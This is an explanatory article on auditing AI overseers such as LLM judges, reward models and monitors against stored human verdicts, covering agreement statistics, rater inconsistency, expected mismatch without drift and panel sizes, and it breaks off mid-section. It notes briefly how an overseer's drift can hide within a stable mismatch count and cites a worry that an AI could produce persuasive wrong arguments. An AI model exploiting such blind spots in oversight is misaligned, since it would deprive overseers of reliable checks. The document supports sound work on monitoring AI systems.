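# Using distributions of human judgments, not single verdicts, as the baseline for auditing AI overseers

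## What does an audit of an AI overseer against earlier human judgments compare?

An AI overseer is an AI system that judges the outputs or actions of other AI systems. Some overseers are language models that grade answers according to written instructions, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". Others are reward models, which score a model's answers during training, or monitors, which check a system in use for behaviour its operators do not want. Developers rely on overseers because AI systems produce far more than people could read. Overseers can also be wrong, and auditors usually check them by comparing their verdicts with those people gave on the same cases. Earlier human verdicts form a baseline that an auditor can reuse to see whether the overseer has drifted, meaning that it now judges the same cases differently.

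HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions, uses a grading model as its overseer. The grader, originally GPT-4.1, marks whether an answer meets each criterion written by physicians. HealthBench also includes human verdicts for checking the grader. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) count 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians, on 29,511 items in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Each item is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation. Typically two physicians judged each item, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the items.

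*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system that writes hundreds of thousands of short explanations a week of why the service recommends a title. The overseer, a language-model judge, decides which explanations people see by passing or failing each one on a set of criteria. When an explanation fails, the writing model receives the judge's reason and gets up to three more attempts. If the explanation still fails, the system drops it. Every week, at least three human raters judge each explanation in a sample of about 300, and Netflix compares the judge's verdicts with those of the majority.

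### Why earlier judgments serve as the reference

Overseers change. A company may retrain its judge or rewrite the judge's instructions. Many judges are models hosted by someone else, and *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that the host can change the version or the scoring prompt without telling users. Even a user who wants to keep the old model cannot always do so. OpenAI, for example, deprecates models and later shuts them down, after which they no longer accept requests through the standard interface.

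Scores depend on which model does the grading, even when the criteria are the same. *MedPsy* (2026) reports HealthBench results from three grading models that applied the same physician-written criteria. The main rankings held across all three, but one grader gave uniformly higher scores than the other two, and another was the strictest throughout. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that the gap between its own grader's scores and OpenAI's published scores varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant could not remove it.

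If auditors ask people again each time, the people may have changed too, and the overseer may be part of the reason. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, raised a general form of this worry in December 2018 posts listed on the index page *Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike those in their training, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable in unfamiliar situations. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help could produce wrong but extremely persuasive arguments.

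Later experiments have found smaller, more ordinary versions of the effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether the average expression in arrays of twelve faces was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder. Before working with the AI, participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 arrays alongside an AI strongly biased towards "more sad", always answering once before they saw its response. Those first answers rose to 56.3% "more sad" on average and 61.4% in the last block, so participants had picked up the AI's bias and applied it to faces before seeing the AI's answer. Working with an accurate AI improved people's judgments.

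Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, come closer to an auditor's situation. They had online workers tag excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, with five workers per excerpt. When the workers saw no suggestions, their majority verdicts included 40% of GPT-4's proposed tags. When they saw GPT-4's tags first, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human tags using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and superfluous tags. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted workers and 0.79 against those who had seen its text suggestions. Its tags were the same in both calculations, so an auditor who collected fresh labels from workers shown those suggestions would have wrongly recorded a large improvement in the model.

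Expertise may not protect against this. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), AI recommendations shifted the threshold at which people made a positive call, for experts as much as for novices. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, review a case in which medical trainees repeated an AI's systematic error in later decisions they made alone, though they also did slightly better on some cases the AI had got right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the tendency to over-rely on automated output seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Sorting faces for an hour differs greatly from a year of professional grading, so these experiments leave open how far the judgments of a working group of raters would shift, but they make it unsafe to assume there would be no shift.

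The overseer has not influenced verdicts that people recorded before they worked with it and without seeing its suggestions. Those verdicts still include any mistakes the people made.

### The simplest audit, step by step

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard check on a language-model judge. Evaluators collect several human ratings of each item, merge them into one "gold label", and take a high rate of agreement with those labels as a sign that the judge is good. To audit the judge over time, they only need to store the labels and repeat the comparison.

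1. The auditor chooses the items. An item is one case to judge, such as an answer, a comment or a pair of responses.
2. A panel judges every item. A panel is a group of raters whom the auditor recruits and instructs in the same way.
3. The auditor reduces the panel's verdicts on each item to the most common one, the majority label.
4. The auditor stores the items with their majority labels. This is the baseline.
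5. Months later, the current version of the overseer judges the same items.
6. The auditor counts the mismatches, meaning the items on which the overseer's verdict differs from the stored label.

Running the overseer once at the start as well helps show whether it has drifted. If it mismatched 15 labels in 100 on its first day and mismatches 15 now, it may not have drifted at all. Netflix's weekly check differs from this procedure at step 4 because it uses new human labels each week, so it compares the judge with people's current views.

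### Counting agreement

The simplest summary is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two sources of verdicts match. It has a well-known weakness when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two overseers judge a baseline of 100 items, 80 with the stored label "acceptable" and 20 with "unacceptable".

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Says "acceptable" on the 80 acceptable items | 70 | 80 |
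| Says "unacceptable" on the 20 unacceptable items | 10 | 0 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.38 | −0.11 |

Overseer B approves everything and is useless as a filter, yet its percentage agreement equals A's. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement would occur if each source kept its overall habits but gave its verdicts at random. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

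$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Overseer A and the baseline each approve 80 items in total, so chance would produce agreement of $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Kappa is then $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.375$, where 1 means perfect agreement. For overseer B, chance agreement is 0.80 and kappa is zero.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement and is calculated as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed share of mismatches and $D_e$ is the share expected if pairs were drawn at random from a pool of all the verdicts from both sources. For overseer A, the pool holds 160 "acceptable" and 40 "unacceptable" verdicts, a random pair differs 32.2% of the time, and alpha is $1 - 0.20/0.322 = 0.38$. Because the verdicts are pooled, alpha is lower when one source is more lenient overall than the other, which is why overseer B's alpha falls below zero. Alpha can also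 be used with any number of raters, with gaps where a rater skipped an item, and with ordered scales such as one to five. Researchers use both statistics to measure inter-rater agreement, or how much different people agree on the same items.

Correcting for chance can reverse which group of raters appears to agree more. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items. Their kappa was 0.512, which implies chance agreement of about 50%. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort grading criteria into kinds. The models agreed more often, 80% of the time, but chance would have produced 65%, so their kappa (Fleiss' version, for more than two raters) was only 0.43.

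### What one label per item leaves out

All of these figures are calculated against the stored label, so they omit any information the auditor discarded at step 3. Suppose ten raters judge two items. All ten call the first "acceptable", while six call the second "acceptable" and four call it "unacceptable". The baseline records both items as "acceptable". If the overseer returns "unacceptable" on both, the audit counts two equal mismatches, even though the overseer contradicts all ten raters on the first item and agrees with four of them on the second. A rater picked at random from the panel would mismatch the second item's label 40% of the time.

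Even the votes simplify what the raters thought. Guerdan and colleagues note that a rater who finds both answers reasonable must still pick one when the form allows only one. A 6–4 vote could therefore come from ten raters who all found both answers reasonable, or from six who were sure of one answer and four who were sure of the other.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), the computational linguist Barbara Plank makes the general case for keeping the differences between raters' judgments. Plank proposes the term "human label variation" for plausible differences, whether they come from an ambiguous item, subjectivity, or a question with several correct answers. Plank separates these from errors such as slips of attention, and prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the views cannot all hold. Plank grants that a single true label makes sense for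 a question like whether a picture contains a bird, but says it often does not for one like whether a comment is toxic. The paper asks researchers to publish every rater's label and to evaluate models against more than the majority answer. It is a position paper that draws on other people's data. Its weak point, which Plank acknowledges as an open problem, is that no one can yet cleanly tell an error from a hard case, so an auditor who keeps all the votes also keeps careless ones.

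### Three causes of a mismatch

A mismatch can mean that the overseer changed, which is what the audit is meant to detect. In that case, the stored label was sound and the earlier version of the overseer matched it, but the new version does not.

A mismatch can also mean that human standards changed. Stored labels are fixed, so a change in standards creates a mismatch with them only if the overseer is updated. At Netflix, when reviewers repeatedly find a kind of bad explanation that the guidelines missed, the company's experts revise the guidelines and re-tune the judge to match. An older label may then conflict with the judge even though the judge does exactly what the company now wants. Gradual, unrecorded shifts in standards can have the same effect if developers retrain the overseer on recent human verdicts. If an audit uses fresh labels and the panel's standards have changed but the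 overseer hasn't, the mismatch looks as if the overseer caused it.

A mismatch can also arise because the stored label was unreliable from the start. The panel may have split 6–4, two raters may have disagreed and left someone else to break the tie, or a tired rater may have pressed the wrong key. Such labels produce mismatches even when neither the overseer nor anyone's standards have changed, because another panel, or the same raters on another day, might have chosen a different label.

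The count at step 6 adds all of these together. The simple audit therefore gives the same result for twelve mismatches on unanimous items, which would be alarming, as for twelve on items with 6–4 votes, which might not indicate a problem.

Three remedies have been proposed. The first is to store the label distribution, the share of the panel's verdicts that went to each answer, so that the baseline for the divided item is 60/40 instead of "acceptable". The second is to measure drift relative to the disagreement among the earlier raters, and raise an alarm only when the overseer differs from them more than they differed from one another. The third is to leave out contested items, those on which the earlier raters were substantially divided, and audit the rest. This discards the very cases that a stored distribution would describe, so an auditor has to choose, at least in part, between the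 first and third remedies. No published comparison of all three on a single overseer has been found, and much of the evidence about them comes from research on human labelling and on validating language-model judges.

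## How many verdicts would change with no drift at all?

To interpret 150 mismatches among 1,000 items, an auditor needs to know how many to expect if neither the overseer nor anyone's standards had changed. Researchers can measure this number, the audit's null value, by having people judge the same items again, or calculate it from how earlier raters split their votes.

### When people judge the same items twice

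Researchers rarely measure intra-rater agreement, which is how consistently a rater judges the same items when shown them again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported it. Over half of those concerned machine translation. Many of them repeated the items within a single session, when raters could still remember their first answers.

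Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which raters labelled the same items twice, two weeks apart, using 50 items from each of four published English datasets. Raters decided whether a text was offensive; whether a text was positive, negative or objective; whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither; and whether a phrase referred to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" does not). The raters were crowdworkers in the United States with English as their first language and a perfect approval record. Of the 30 who began, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks.

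| Task | Two raters agree | A rater agrees with their own earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment between sentences | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Reference of a phrase | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the items. Even the most consistent rater repeated only 81.5% of verdicts, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so a few careless workers cannot explain the result. The researchers chose items on which the original raters had disagreed a lot. A quarter is therefore an estimate for hard cases, and the rate should be lower for an ordinary baseline. The sample was also small, and the researchers accept that inattention may explain some of the changes.

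*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) had earlier reported nearly the same number in an experiment on hate speech labels in English and German. Raters repeated their own verdicts 74.5% of the time on average, after a similar gap. The study did not find the expected drop in stability when the language changed between rounds.

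The 2025 experiment also examined why people change their answers. An item looks subjective if raters disagree with one another but each sticks to one answer, and ambiguous or difficult if each rater also changes answers. To test this idea, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. They often disagreed on the sorting (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks), and their categories did not predict how stable the verdicts were. An auditor can measure how often raters change their answers, but can't yet tell why from those measurements.

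Comparing AI answers is closer to an overseer's work. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of AI answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases, not much better than chance. The researchers decided to test models only on the strong preferences.

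### Experts change their verdicts too

A single expert outlined and named every object in the ADE20K image dataset. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) had this expert relabel 61 images after six months. On average, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label. On the rest, the expert drew an outline differently (5.7% of pixels), used another name, such as "truck" for a big "car" (6.0%), or marked an object in only one of the two rounds (5.9%). The naming changes were concentrated in a few images, because renaming one large region of ground as snow changes many pixels at once. In the median image, they affected only 0.3% of pixels. Two outside raters who labelled 20 of the images differed from the expert on 58.5% and 75% of pixels, far more than the 17.6% on which the expert's own two rounds differed.

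More interpretive work can be much less stable, even for the person who designed the labels. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied an expert who read three Sumerian myths three times each, with five weeks to ten months between readings. Each time, the expert divided the text into segments and assigned each one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". Kappa between readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. In two of the myths, a later reading often went through the same functions but started them one step earlier or later. A line-by-line comparison counts such a shift as a run of mismatches, even though the two interpretations are much the same. The study had only one reader and no answer key, so it shows that self-agreement can be this low but doesn't establish what is typical.

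Stable totals can hide changes in individual verdicts. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 raters marked which of 20 techniques of social influence appeared in AI-generated texts about teenagers. Each rater labelled 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch. The raters applied 1,821 technique labels to those 30 texts in the first round and 1,816 in the second, but on average they kept only 65% of the labels for a given technique. They kept about 75% for flattery and 41% for "liking", a vaguer category. An auditor who checked only an overseer's overall rate of "unacceptable" verdicts could miss changes just as large.

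Some of the second verdicts may have been better. Psychologists and communication experts were more consistent with themselves than the other raters (alpha 0.51 against 0.39), and they described more intentions and consequences the second time. All groups became more confident. A language model given 30 labelled examples did slightly better with labels from the second round than with labels from the first (overlap score 0.536 against 0.521). So "no drift" is a simplification for people who are still learning a task, because some of the apparent noise in their verdicts comes from practice.

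### Some tasks are far more stable

The null value can also be close to zero. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI answers, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. The researchers concluded that rater variability could not explain much of the gap between people and the AI judges they tested. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw some pairs of answers a second time, after a substantial delay and in reverse order. On a five-point scale, their scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points.

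Stability can differ just as much between questions about the same text. Markiewicz and colleagues used the dataset from *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026). When its raters judged whether the person in the text gave in to the influence, their kappa was 0.91. When they rated how serious the consequences would be, it was 0.14, even though that version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The 0.91 is somewhat inflated because it leaves out the many cases in which raters answered "hard to assess". Still, an auditor could not use a null value from one of these questions for the other, let alone one from sentiment labels for safety verdicts. The null value has to come from the same question, asked about the same kind of item.

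### The effect of time

Two of the papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed deliberately varied the time between first and repeat judgments. One, on matching words between a text and its translation, had raters repeat the work after one week, two weeks and a month, and found that consistency fell steadily. The other used gaps from a few minutes to a few days and also found more changes after longer gaps. An auditor who reuses a baseline for a year is relying on it for much longer than either paper tested.

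In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers independently labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on tweets where the first and last verdicts were more than a day apart.

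The study measured agreement between different people, and nobody judged a tweet twice, so it doesn't show that people changed their minds overnight. The long gaps also came mostly in the later batches, when the raters, who were students, had tests and deadlines. Two of them had begun to give the same label many times in a row, which suggests fatigue. The figure for the shortest gaps is also suspect. Three people reached the same tweet within the same minute 901 times, so they were probably working in step, which may have made their verdicts less independent. Tweet length and language made almost no difference to agreement, so harder tweets are an unlikely explanation. The study does show that labelling conditions can change agreement a lot, so an auditor should record when each verdict was given as well as the verdict itself.

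### When new people judge old items

Most audits that collect fresh verdicts will not have the original raters. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of what happens without them. Raters saw an image and a sentence, and judged whether the image made the sentence definitely true, made it definitely false, or left it open. The researchers chose 225 items that each had a single label in an older dataset, e-SNLI-VE, with 75 items per label, and collected five new verdicts on each item.

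The new majority matched the old label on 82.7% of the "definitely false" items, 69.3% of the "definitely true" ones and 70.7% of those left open. Altogether, 58 of the 225 labels (26%) changed, although the images and sentences were the same. Most changes were to or from the middle answer, and direct flips between true and false were rare. If an overseer had returned exactly the old labels, an audit against the new ones would have counted it wrong on about a quarter of the items.

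### Calculating the mismatch without drift

Repeating the labelling is expensive. If the auditor has kept each item's votes, the expected mismatch follows from them.

For one item, let $p_k$ be the share of raters who would choose answer $k$. Draw two raters at random and have them judge the item independently. Both choose answer $k$ with probability $p_k \times p_k$, so they match with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, and

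$$P(\text{two verdicts differ}) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

If the auditor compares a fresh verdict with the majority label, the two match whenever the rater gives the most common answer. Therefore

$$P(\text{a verdict differs from the majority label}) = 1 - \max_k p_k.$$

On an item with a 70/30 split, two independent verdicts differ with probability $1 - (0.7^2 + 0.3^2) = 0.42$, while one verdict differs from the majority label with probability 0.30.

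Suppose a baseline has 1,000 items, each with two possible answers. Raters split 95/5 on 700 of them, 70/30 on 200, and 50/50 on the remaining 100, where a coin toss decides the "majority" label.

| Items | Split | Two single verdicts differ | One verdict differs from the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 95/5 | 66.5 | 35 |
| 200 | 70/30 | 84 | 60 |
| 100 | 50/50 | 50 | 50 |
| **1,000** | | **200.5 (20%)** | **145 (14.5%)** |

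When the auditor stored one verdict per item, a fifth of the verdicts differ even though nobody has changed their mind and no overseer has drifted. The 300 divided items account for 134 of the 200.5 mismatches, or two thirds, and for about three quarters when the baseline is majority labels. Leaving these items out would make the audit find far fewer mismatches, but that remedy has its own drawbacks.

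These counts are averages. In about 95 audits out of 100, the number of mismatches would fall between 178 and 223 with single stored verdicts, and between 125 and 165 with majority labels. The auditor's 150 mismatches would be typical of a human judge if the stored labels were majorities, but surprisingly few if they were single verdicts.

### Bringing back the same raters

The formula for two verdicts assumes two different people. A rater who returns to an item should differ less from their own first verdict, because some differences between people last. Suppose each rater has a personal probability $r_k$ of giving answer $k$, and draws afresh from it each time. Two verdicts from one rater then differ, on average, with probability $1 - \sum_k E[r_k^2]$. Since $E[r_k^2] = p_k^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r_k)$,

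$$P(\text{two raters differ}) - P(\text{one rater differs over time}) = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}(r_k).$$

The gap between the two rates therefore measures how much raters' leanings really vary from person to person.

In a 2025 experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, two raters differed on 33.3% of items, and a single rater differed from their own earlier answer on 25.8%. On this model, lasting differences between people explain only 7.5 of the 33.3 points, and individual inconsistency explains the rest, about three quarters of the total. Lasting differences were largest in the entailment task, at 14 of 41 points. The split is rough because remembering the first round would make people look more consistent than they are, while a genuine change of view would do the opposite.

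Rehiring the original panel would therefore remove less than a quarter of the expected mismatches on items like these. The finding that raters agree with themselves more than with each other seems dependable. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), which covered 13 languages and several further datasets, found this pattern in all but one dataset, where many of the Spanish labels were poor.

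### What the formulas take for granted

Estimates of how many verdicts would change without drift require the same pool of raters, the same instructions, the same answer options and similar working conditions. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) includes these conditions in its definition of $p_k$, where the shares depend on the population, guideline, context and set of labels, not on the text alone. The two verdicts must also be independent, and the students who labelled in step may have violated this condition.

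The relabelled images show how far off the estimate can be when those conditions fail. Riedler and colleagues report that all five new raters agreed on 92 items, four agreed on 68, and the other 65 were more divided. From those splits, one verdict should differ from the majority on about 18% of the items. The old labels differed on 26%. Part of the gap arises because each of the five raters helped to choose the majority, which makes 18% too low for an outsider. The old labels also came from other people, and the researchers picked items by their old label, which can over-represent labels that were flukes. An auditor who saw 26% where the formula gave 18% might have reported drift in a dataset that had not changed.

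The shares also have to be close to the truth, and a few votes per item may not be enough for that. Inoshita estimated the lowest possible error on GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion by about 3.4 raters each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, different statistical methods applied to the same votes gave estimates from 26% to 39%.

Finally, the auditor must decide what counts as a mismatch. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas and allowed ties. Two people gave the same answer only 44% of the time, but they gave opposite preferences just 10% of the time, because in most disagreements one of them had called a tie. The null value is therefore 56% if every difference counts as a mismatch and 10% if only opposite preferences count. On scales with ties or several points, an auditor who counts every difference as a full mismatch will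 compare the overseer with a very noisy baseline.

### How an overseer can beat the human rate

An overseer can disagree with people less often than people disagree with one another. The main hypothesis of the 2016 study of Twitter sentiment was that agreement between raters approximates an upper bound on how well a classifier can do. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to argue against this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, and the formulas above show why they were right.

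Suppose the overseer gives answer $k$ with probability $q_k$. It differs from a randomly chosen rater with probability

$$1 - \sum_k q_k p_k.$$

The sum is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest share. The overseer gets its lowest mismatch rate, $1 - \max_k p_k$, by always giving the most common answer. A random rater gives each verdict as often as the panel does, with $q_k = p_k$, and so mismatches another rater at the higher rate of $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$.

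On the 1,000 items, an overseer that always gives the majority answer would differ from single human verdicts 14.5% of the time, while people differ from one another 20% of the time. Its advantage grows when verdicts are compared with the stored majority labels. It matches all 900 items that have a true majority and, by chance, half of the 100 evenly split items, so its mismatch rate is 5%, against 14.5% for a typical rater. Any rater who sometimes sides with a minority does worse than this overseer. The overseer can achieve this without better judgment than the panel, by consistently giving the majority answer, even on a 70/30 item where the minority has the better argument.

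Real model judges sometimes agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave exactly the same answer as human raters 64% and 65% of the time, against 44% between humans, though the human figure is imprecise, with an interval from 30% to 58%. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a language model that labelled records of AI agents' work agreed with three experts on 95.7% of labels, while the experts agreed with one another on 92.6%. The researchers took this as a sign that the model's labels were about as good as the experts', or slightly better. They may be right, but a model that had only learned the most common answer would produce the same pattern.

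Physicians in HealthBench disagreed with each other 22.5% of the time, but that rate alone doesn't determine how closely an overseer could match a single physician. The rate would arise if physicians split about 87/13 on every item, in which case the best possible overseer would differ from a single physician 13% of the time. It would also arise if they split evenly on 45% of the items and agreed completely on the rest, in which case the best possible overseer would differ 22.5% of the time. A grader that matched single physicians on 80% of items would be seven points below the best possible score in the first case, but above what any honest overseer could expect to score in the second. Inoshita treats a score clearly above the limit as a warning sign, since it suggests that someone underestimated the limit, mixed up the kinds of label, or let the test answers leak into the model.

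### Reading a mismatch count

Overseers add some noise of their own. *Distill, Debate, Discover* reports that when the order of the two ideas was swapped, Claude Opus 4.8 kept the same preference only 72% to 76% of the time on significance and clarity, even though the model had not changed. Shvets also ran three model families ten times each with the same or nearly the same instructions, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85 between runs. An auditor can easily measure this noise by running the unchanged overseer twice on the day the baseline is made, and should keep the order and wording of the items fixed from then on.

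Even with a good null value, the total can be misleading. The table shows the expected number of mismatches between each of three imaginary overseers and the majority labels of the 1,000 items.

| Overseer | 700 items at 95/5 | 200 items at 70/30 | 100 items at 50/50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Votes like a random rater | 35 | 60 | 50 | 145 |
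| Follows the majority except on some clear items | 95 | 0 | 50 | 145 |

The last two overseers both have exactly the same total as a human. But the last one contradicts a near-unanimous panel on 95 items, while a human would do so on 35. If the items were requests for dangerous help, those 60 extra verdicts might matter more than everything else in the table.

Mismatch counts can also mislead an auditor when an overseer changes from one kind to another. If an update turned the overseer that votes like a random rater into one that always gives the majority answer, about 145 of its 1,000 verdicts would change, but its mismatches would fall from 145 to 50. An auditor watching only for a rise would miss the drift. The reverse update would nearly triple the mismatches, but an auditor who checked only that the new total was within the human range would accept it.

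## How many votes per item make a usable baseline?

The formulas for expected mismatches use each item's true vote shares, but an auditor has only estimates of these. Anyone who stores label distributions also assumes that another group of similar raters would produce much the same distributions. How safe this assumption is depends largely on the number of votes per item.

### Low agreement, steady vote shares

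In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) examined labelling tasks that had been run several times. In five of them, raters watched short news videos and ticked the relevant concepts on a list. Four of these tasks each covered one kind of concept (events, people, locations or organisations), and the fifth mixed all four. Fifteen raters judged each video, and each task ran three times, at least three months apart.

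The raters disagreed a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.25 and 0.44 within a single run. But when Inel and colleagues calculated the share of raters who ticked each concept, the shares from any two runs of a task had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.91. Raters from different runs also agreed with each other about as well as raters from the same run, so the later groups were not simply stricter or more lenient. Some people may have taken part more than once, which could have raised these figures a little.

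Both results can hold because averaging cancels much of the disagreement. If single votes have reliability $\alpha$, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory predicts that the averages of two separate groups of $n$ raters will correlate at about

$$r_n = \frac{n\alpha}{1 + (n-1)\alpha}.$$

With alphas of 0.25 to 0.44, this gives 0.83 to 0.92 for 15 raters, very close to what the study found, but only 0.50 to 0.70 for three. The steadiness therefore came from having 15 votes per item, and an auditor with three should not expect it.

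The same study found much weaker correlations for facial expressions. Raters chose from 30 emotions for each of about 1,000 short recordings, with only two raters per recording in each run. In the best pair of runs, correlations ranged from about zero for "realization" to 0.72 for "love". Two votes can only give a share of 0, 50% or 100%, so many of these correlations would have been low in any case. The runs also used raters from different places, which affected the correlations too. For "contentment", alpha was 0.50 in Kuala Lumpur and 0.71 in Budapest, but the two cities' vote shares correlated at −0.09, a difference that more votes from either city would not have removed.

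### Where the estimates of "raters needed" come from

Inel and colleagues also estimated how many raters each task needs. For each group size from three upwards, they randomly drew that many raters for every item and calculated alpha, repeating this 100 times. They chose the smallest size for which the standard deviation of alpha was not significantly above 0.01.

| Task | Items | Alpha across runs | Raters needed |
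|---|---|---|---|
| Video concepts, all kinds | 969 | 0.40–0.44 | 6 |
| People in videos | 234 | 0.39–0.41 | 11 |
| Locations in videos | 223 | 0.30–0.38 | 11 |
| Events in videos | 208 | 0.37–0.44 | 12 |
| Organisations in videos | 59 | 0.25–0.30 | 14 |
| Problems in product reviews | 20 | 0.20–0.41 | about 90 |
| Type of message in crisis tweets | 20 | 0.59–0.72 | 85–95 |

The estimates rise steadily as the number of items falls. A simple explanation is that alpha is an average over items, and an average over 20 items varies more than one over 969. The researchers suggest instead that the crisis tweets might need better selected and trained raters, but those raters agreed more than any others in the table. These figures show how many raters give a stable alpha for a dataset of a certain size, not how many votes are needed to estimate the share on one item accurately, which is what a stored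 distribution needs.

### Sampling error in a vote share

Suppose 70% of the people an auditor could recruit would call an answer "acceptable". A panel of $n$ independent raters will record a share near 0.7, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}.$$

| Votes | Standard error of the share | Chance that the majority label is the less popular answer |
|---|---|---|
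| 3 | 0.26 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.05 | below 0.1% |

The last column assumes that a coin toss settles ties. Halving the standard error takes four times as many votes.

Most datasets are near the top of the table. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reports that three to five labels per item is conventional, and traces the convention to research on training models, where labels serve a different purpose than they do in evaluation.

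With three votes, a panel can only record a share of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If two panels from the same pool judge the 70/30 item, they will record different splits 65% of the time, and their shares will be 28 percentage points apart on average. Their majority labels will differ 34% of the time. So for a single item, three votes are hardly a steadier reference than one verdict. They are still useful when averaged across many items, because the errors go in both directions and mostly cancel.

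### Small panels understate disagreement

Having only a few votes per item makes people look more united than they are, and this error doesn't cancel out across items. On an item that divides people 50/50, three raters can't record an even split, and a quarter of the time they all agree.

The effect on an audit can be large. In the earlier baseline of 1,000 items (700 at 95/5, 200 at 70/30 and 100 at 50/50), fresh human verdicts, one per item, would differ from the true majority answer on 145 items on average. An auditor who has three votes per item and treats the recorded shares as the true ones would expect only 100 mismatches. But some of the stored majority labels are wrong by chance, so fresh verdicts would differ from about 167 stored labels, two thirds more than the auditor expected, even if nothing had drifted.

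Counting pairs of raters avoids this problem when the aim is to estimate how often two people disagree. In a 2–1 vote, two of the three pairs differ. Averaged over items, the share of differing pairs is correct for any panel size, so two votes per item are enough. HealthBench's 22.5% disagreement rate, for example, comes mostly from pairs of physicians, and its standard error would be only a quarter of a percentage point if the items were independent. But we can tell almost nothing from two votes about whether a particular item is contested.

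### What a hundred votes revealed

A few datasets have enough votes to test how well small panels do. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced the best known, ChaosNLI, which has 100 new votes on each of 4,645 items. For 3,113 of these, raters read a short context and judged whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. The researchers took these items from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, choosing ones on which only three of the five original raters had supported the majority label.

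The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one drastic reversal, three of the five original raters had accepted that a woman on a bench wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters said that this was neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect. Another item went from a 3–2 split to a 50–50 tie.

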